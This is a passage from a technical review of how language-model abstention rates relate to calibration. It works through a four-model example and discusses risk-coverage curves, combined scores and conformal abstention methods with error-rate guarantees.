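However, added text doesn't always raise confidence. In Pagadala and colleagues' experiment, Gemma and Qwen abstained more when given passages without the answer. In the Victorian legal questions, similar passages reduced attempts when the answer was present. Neither higher confidence nor a lower threshold for answering would explain that drop.

Okumura's results fit the third explanation better. A request for a plan adds no evidence about what caused the business results, so a model has no good reason to become more confident about the cause. The request does show that the user wants a recommendation.

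A confident earlier reply could have made Gemma abstain less either by making it believe the supplied answer or by lowering its threshold for answering. Gemma repeated the supplied answer in 160 of the 193 cases where it stopped abstaining, but this doesn't distinguish the two causes. The supplied answer was Gemma's own earlier guess, and a lower threshold could have led it to make the same guess again. Researchers could separate the causes with Kumaran and colleagues' method of measuring confidence while the model has no option to abstain. If the earlier reply raised that confidence, belief would be at least part of the cause. If Gemma answered more often at the same level of confidence, its threshold must have fallen.

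## What an abstention rate shows about calibration, and what it does not

A model's abstention rate depends on its confidence, its threshold and the difficulty of the questions, and a single figure can't separate them.

Suppose four models with the same knowledge take a test of 100 questions: 40 easy, 30 medium and 30 hard. If they had to answer every question, each model would have a 90% chance of being right on each easy question, 50% on each medium one and 10% on each hard one, so it would get 54 right on average.

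- **Model A** is calibrated, so its confidence is 90%, 50% and 10%. It abstains below 30%.
- **Model B** has the same confidence as A but abstains below 70%.
- **Model C** also abstains below 70%, but it is overconfident. Its confidence is 95%, 80% and 40%.
- **Model D** abstains on 30 questions at random.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
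| A | 51 | 19 | 30 | 73% |
| B | 36 | 4 | 60 | 90% |
| C | 51 | 19 | 30 | 73% |
| D | 38 | 32 | 30 | 54% |

A, C and D have the same abstention rate, although C is badly calibrated and D abstains whether or not its answer would be correct. B abstains twice as often as A, yet the two are equally well calibrated. The Artificial Analysis hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration either, since it is 39% for A and 6% for B.

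Accuracy on answered questions does show that D's abstentions avoid no more errors than random abstentions would, since D gets 54% right, exactly what it would get by answering everything. This doesn't prove that D's confidence is poorly calibrated, because D could have the same calibrated confidence as A and fail to use it when deciding whether to abstain.

### Why A and C look the same

A and C make the same decision on every question. C's confidence in the medium questions is 30 points too high, but it still answers them because that confidence is above its higher threshold. More generally, a model with confidence p and threshold t makes the same decisions as one with confidence f(p) and threshold f(t), where f is any function that preserves order. No statistic calculated from one set of answers and abstentions can distinguish two such models, however many questions the test has.

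A similar problem affects tests of when to use a tool. Dong and colleagues compare Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini on When2Call, which includes cases where a model should call a tool and cases where it shouldn't. Averaged over the two kinds of case, Gemma's accuracy is 65% and Phi's is 64%. But Gemma rarely calls the tool, even when it should, while Phi calls it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't. The accuracy figures don't show that Gemma needs to call the tool more often and Phi less often.

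### Changing the threshold

A and C answer different numbers of questions if the prompt tells them to answer only when they are more than 75% confident, and they comply. A now answers only the 40 easy questions and gets 90% of them right. C still answers 70, because it is 80% confident in its answers to the medium questions, and its accuracy stays at 73%. A 75% threshold corresponds to gaining one point for a right answer and losing three for a wrong one. A therefore scores 36 − 12 = 24 points, and C scores 51 − 57 = −6, which is less than the zero it would get by never answering.

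At a threshold of 45%, A and C would both answer the same 70 questions, and at 85% the same 40. At 35%, A would answer 70 and C all 100. An evaluation therefore needs several thresholds to have a good chance of catching the difference between A and C.

The test also fails if the models ignore the instruction. If A kept its own 30% threshold, it would answer 70 questions and look as overconfident as C. If C declined the medium questions only because the instruction mentioned abstaining, it would look calibrated. Since many models barely respond to the stated number, a poor result could mean that a model is overconfident or that it ignored the instruction.

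Researchers can instead keep a model's replies fixed and score them with different penalties. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* does this with published SimpleQA results for eight older models. GPT-4o ranks second by accuracy but sixth when a wrong answer loses one point. When the penalty rises to two points, Claude 3 Sonnet, which didn't attempt 75% of the questions, moves from fourth to first, and o1-preview falls from first to fifth. All eight models score below zero at both penalties. This method helps people choose a model when they know how much harm a wrong answer does, but it can't distinguish A from C, because their scores are equal at every penalty.

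### Forcing answers to declined questions

If a researcher asks each model the questions it declined again and forbids abstention, A and C get 10% right, B gets 30% and D gets 54%. These accuracies measure how well each model chose which questions to decline. They again reveal the problem with D, but not C's overconfidence.

A false abstention can be a good decision. B declined 18 questions that it would have got right, and 15 of these were medium questions. Declining the medium questions was correct at a 70% threshold, because B would have got only half of those it declined right and couldn't predict which half.

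Forced answers have practical problems too. A model may give a different answer when the prompt changes, as GPT-4o sometimes did in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. Results also depend on the grader. When Moon compared models' own abstentions with a selection based on P(True), a rule-based grader detected enough abstentions for the comparison in only four of the twelve model versions. For those four, the models gave up more right answers per 100 abstentions than P(True) did, about 10 more with a language-model grader and about 30 more with the rule-based one.

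Unanswerable questions need matched answerable versions to show whether a model abstains selectively. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) asked 14 models for a value that had been cut from a document, then restored the value and asked again. The models abstained or hedged on 96.6% of the questions when the value was missing and answered 99.2% correctly when it was restored, so their caution on these documents was selective.

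### Measuring confidence separately

The most direct way to tell A from C is to measure their confidence on every question without letting them abstain. This gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 for A and 0.20 for C. Their AUROC is the same, 0.86, because C's confidence is too high but ranks the questions in the same order as A's.

This kind of overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. After Moon rescaled each model's scores with a single fitted number, the extra overconfidence from preference optimisation almost disappeared, and ECE before and after that training then differed by at most 0.015.

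Measuring ECE only on answered questions can be misleading. C's ECE is 0.16 on the 70 questions it answers. If C raised its threshold to 90%, it would answer only the easy questions and its ECE would fall to 0.05, even though its confidence on each question would stay the same. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* therefore argues that calibration figures are strictly comparable only when models answer the same share of questions.

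Asking a model how confident it is after it abstains doesn't show how well calibrated it is, because there is no answer whose accuracy can be compared with the reported confidence. Şenol and colleagues told models to report a confidence of 0 when they gave no answer. Depending on the model, they did so after 7% to 80% of their abstentions. Most of the models that didn't comply usually reported 100%, and some gave figures such as 95%, which may have meant that they were confident in the decision to abstain.

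The result also depends on the type of confidence measured. In Kumaran and colleagues' study, verbal confidence had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for rescaled token probabilities. The same model could therefore be closer to A on one measure and to C on the other.

Researchers can use a model's stated confidence to check its decisions. Wang and colleagues measure policy consistency, the share of decisions that match what the stated confidence and the penalty imply. This is easily confused with calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. C is perfectly consistent when it answers medium questions at a 75% threshold because its confidence is 80%, regardless of how many it gets right.

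Overconfidence can even raise a model's policy consistency, because answering nearly every question is consistent behaviour for a model that is almost always confident. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, all ten models answered nearly every question. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest policy consistency, 62%, but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.73. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest consistency, 12%, and also the lowest ECE, 0.47.

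### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows how a model's error rate changes as it answers a larger share of the questions. The researcher ranks the answers by confidence and keeps only those above a cutoff. For each cutoff, the curve plots the share of kept answers that are wrong (the risk) against the share of questions answered (the coverage).

A, B and C have the same curve, because they rank the questions in the same order:

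| Coverage | Error rate among answers | Models that stop here |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | B |
| 70% | 27% | A and C |
| 100% | 46% | None |

The curve shows that B is more selective than A but not more knowledgeable. D answers 70% of the questions with an error rate of 46%, well above the 27% achievable at the same coverage with the other models' ranking.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises the curve in one number, and lower is better. It is about 0.21 for A, B and C. AURC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so it doesn't reflect C's overconfidence. An ordinary benchmark result, with one abstention rate and one accuracy, gives a single point on the curve. Drawing the whole curve requires a confidence figure for each question.

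### Scores that combine abstention and calibration

Some recent measures try to capture both the quality of a model's confidence and the decisions that follow from it. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, start from users who each accept an answer only if the model's stated confidence, s, is at least their own threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and a rejected one earns 0. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

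score for a right answer = s

score for a wrong answer = s + ln(1 − s)

The average score is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. A scores 0.32 and C scores 0.24, so the measure detects C's overconfidence. B also scores 0.32, because the score doesn't depend on when the model itself abstains. For the same reason, the measure wouldn't detect D's random abstentions if D's confidence were calibrated.

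Tan and colleagues study the use of the same formula as a training reward and show that it penalises overconfidence more than equally large underconfidence. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stating 70% lowers the reward by 0.055 points on average, while stating 30% lowers it by 0.032.

The formula penalizes near-certain mistakes especially heavily. A wrong answer scores −3.6 at 99% confidence and −8.2 at 99.99%. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) points out that one such error can dominate the total. A wrong answer at 100% would score minus infinity, so an evaluation has to cap confidence below 100%, and the choice of cap can affect the ranking.

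Wu and colleagues tested twelve models on SimpleQA, and all scored below zero, meaning that users who relied on the stated confidence would, on average, have done worse than users who rejected every answer. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (0.68 and 0.69) and AURC (0.75 and 0.74), but Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral scored −1.26. Llama made more of its mistakes at close to full confidence.

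Adjusting Llama's confidence with a separate set of marked answers raised its score to 0.02. That prevented the large losses, but a score so close to zero means the confidence figures were still of little use for choosing answers.

The Epistemic Honesty Quotient of Şenol and colleagues does include the model's own abstentions. It gives 30% of the weight to the share of replies that abstain or hedge, 45% to the share that avoid an unqualified false answer, and 25% to calibration (one minus ECE) on unqualified answers. The test has 3,000 questions about invented entities, recent events, obscure facts and values missing from documents. These are results for five of the 14 models:

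| Model | Abstained or hedged | ECE on unqualified answers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 28% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 0.70 | 0.31 |

The two GPT models abstained or hedged equally often, but GPT-5.4 mini was much better calibrated, a difference that an abstention rate doesn't show. Across all 14 models, the correlation between restraint and calibration was 0.33, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.67, which is consistent with either no relation or a fairly strong one.

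The individual figures warrant some caution because half of the questions have no right answer, and on these the ECE is just the model's average confidence. The automatic grader also put the rate at which models abstained or hedged about 14 percentage points too low in a sample that people checked.

The combined score reflects both calibration and a preference for caution. Its formula would give B 0.86 and A 0.70, although their confidence figures are identical. Other weights would be just as defensible where users need more answers and can check them, so the separate components are more informative than the total.

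### Abstention with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal abstention sets a threshold from questions with known answers so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied it to Gemini Pro. The confidence score is based on how many of the model's repeated answers agree. The developer then finds the lowest threshold for which

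(w + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration questions, w is how many of them the system answers wrongly, and α is the limit. The chance of a wrong answer to a new question is then at most α, averaged over the possible sets of calibration questions.

The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines, so a system that always abstains would also satisfy it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that this share is different from the error rate among the answers a user sees. Suppose the limit is 20%, the calibration set is the 100 questions in the example, and a system answers the same 70 questions as A but gets 19 wrong. The system meets the limit, since 20/101 is 19.8%, yet 27% of its answers are wrong.

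Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, limit that second error rate instead. For each possible threshold, they take the error rate among the accepted calibration answers and add a safety margin. One version of the upper bound is

e + √(ln(K/δ) / (2m))

where m is the number of accepted answers, e is the share of them that are wrong, K is the number of thresholds considered, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The method chooses the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this bound below the limit. If there is none, it reports that the limit is unattainable.

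The margin that the bound adds to the observed error rate can be large. With 19 errors in 70 accepted answers (27%), a single threshold and a δ of 5%, the bound is 42%, and it falls to 32% with ten times as many answers at the same error rate. A second version of the bound is usually tighter for small samples. The paper's algorithm omits the correction for trying several thresholds and takes its candidate thresholds from the calibration data, so the proof doesn't cover the algorithm as printed.

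Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, let the developer choose the share of questions to answer, then calculate a lower bound on accuracy among them. The calculation is based on

accuracy on answered questions = share of right answers kept × overall accuracy / coverage

A keeps 51 of its 54 right answers (94.4%), so the bound is 0.944 × 0.54 / 0.70, or about 73%. This is approximate because it treats accuracy on the calibration questions as the model's true accuracy. In tests on six datasets, the method averaged 75% accuracy on answered questions, but it does not guarantee that level. The developer chooses the abstention rate here, so the rate gives no information about the model.

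All three methods assume that the calibration questions and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect the probabilities. Dong and Shinnou's proof requires the stronger condition that the questions are independent draws from the same source. A threshold set on trivia questions may fail after the model is updated or on medical questions, much as Moon's simpler method failed when moved from TriviaQA to PopQA.

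A low guaranteed error rate is not evidence that a model's stated confidence is accurate, because the guarantees don't require calibrated confidence. If a developer raised C's threshold to 90%, C would answer the same questions as B, with the same 10% error rate, but it would still be overconfident. The guarantees also hold when a model's confidence ranks its answers poorly, although the system then has to abstain more often to meet them.

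### What an evaluation should report

Moon argues that an evaluation with a stated scoring rule should report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, and which questions it answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* also wants calibration measures beside accuracy. To support a claim about calibration, an evaluation should report at least:

- the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, along with the model version, effort setting, prompt and rule for counting abstentions;
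- accuracy on the declined questions when the model has to answer, or results on matched answerable versions if the questions are unanswerable;
- coverage and accuracy at several stated thresholds, with a check that the model follows them;
- confidence on every question, measured without an option to abstain, with both ECE and AUROC and a description of how the researchers obtained it.

The first two items are enough to identify D, but identifying C requires one of the others. Confidence measured separately is the safer choice because it doesn't depend on the model following a threshold. When a company doesn't release token probabilities, researchers usually have to rely on verbal confidence or on agreement between repeated answers. Reporting both would show whether the conclusion depends on the method.
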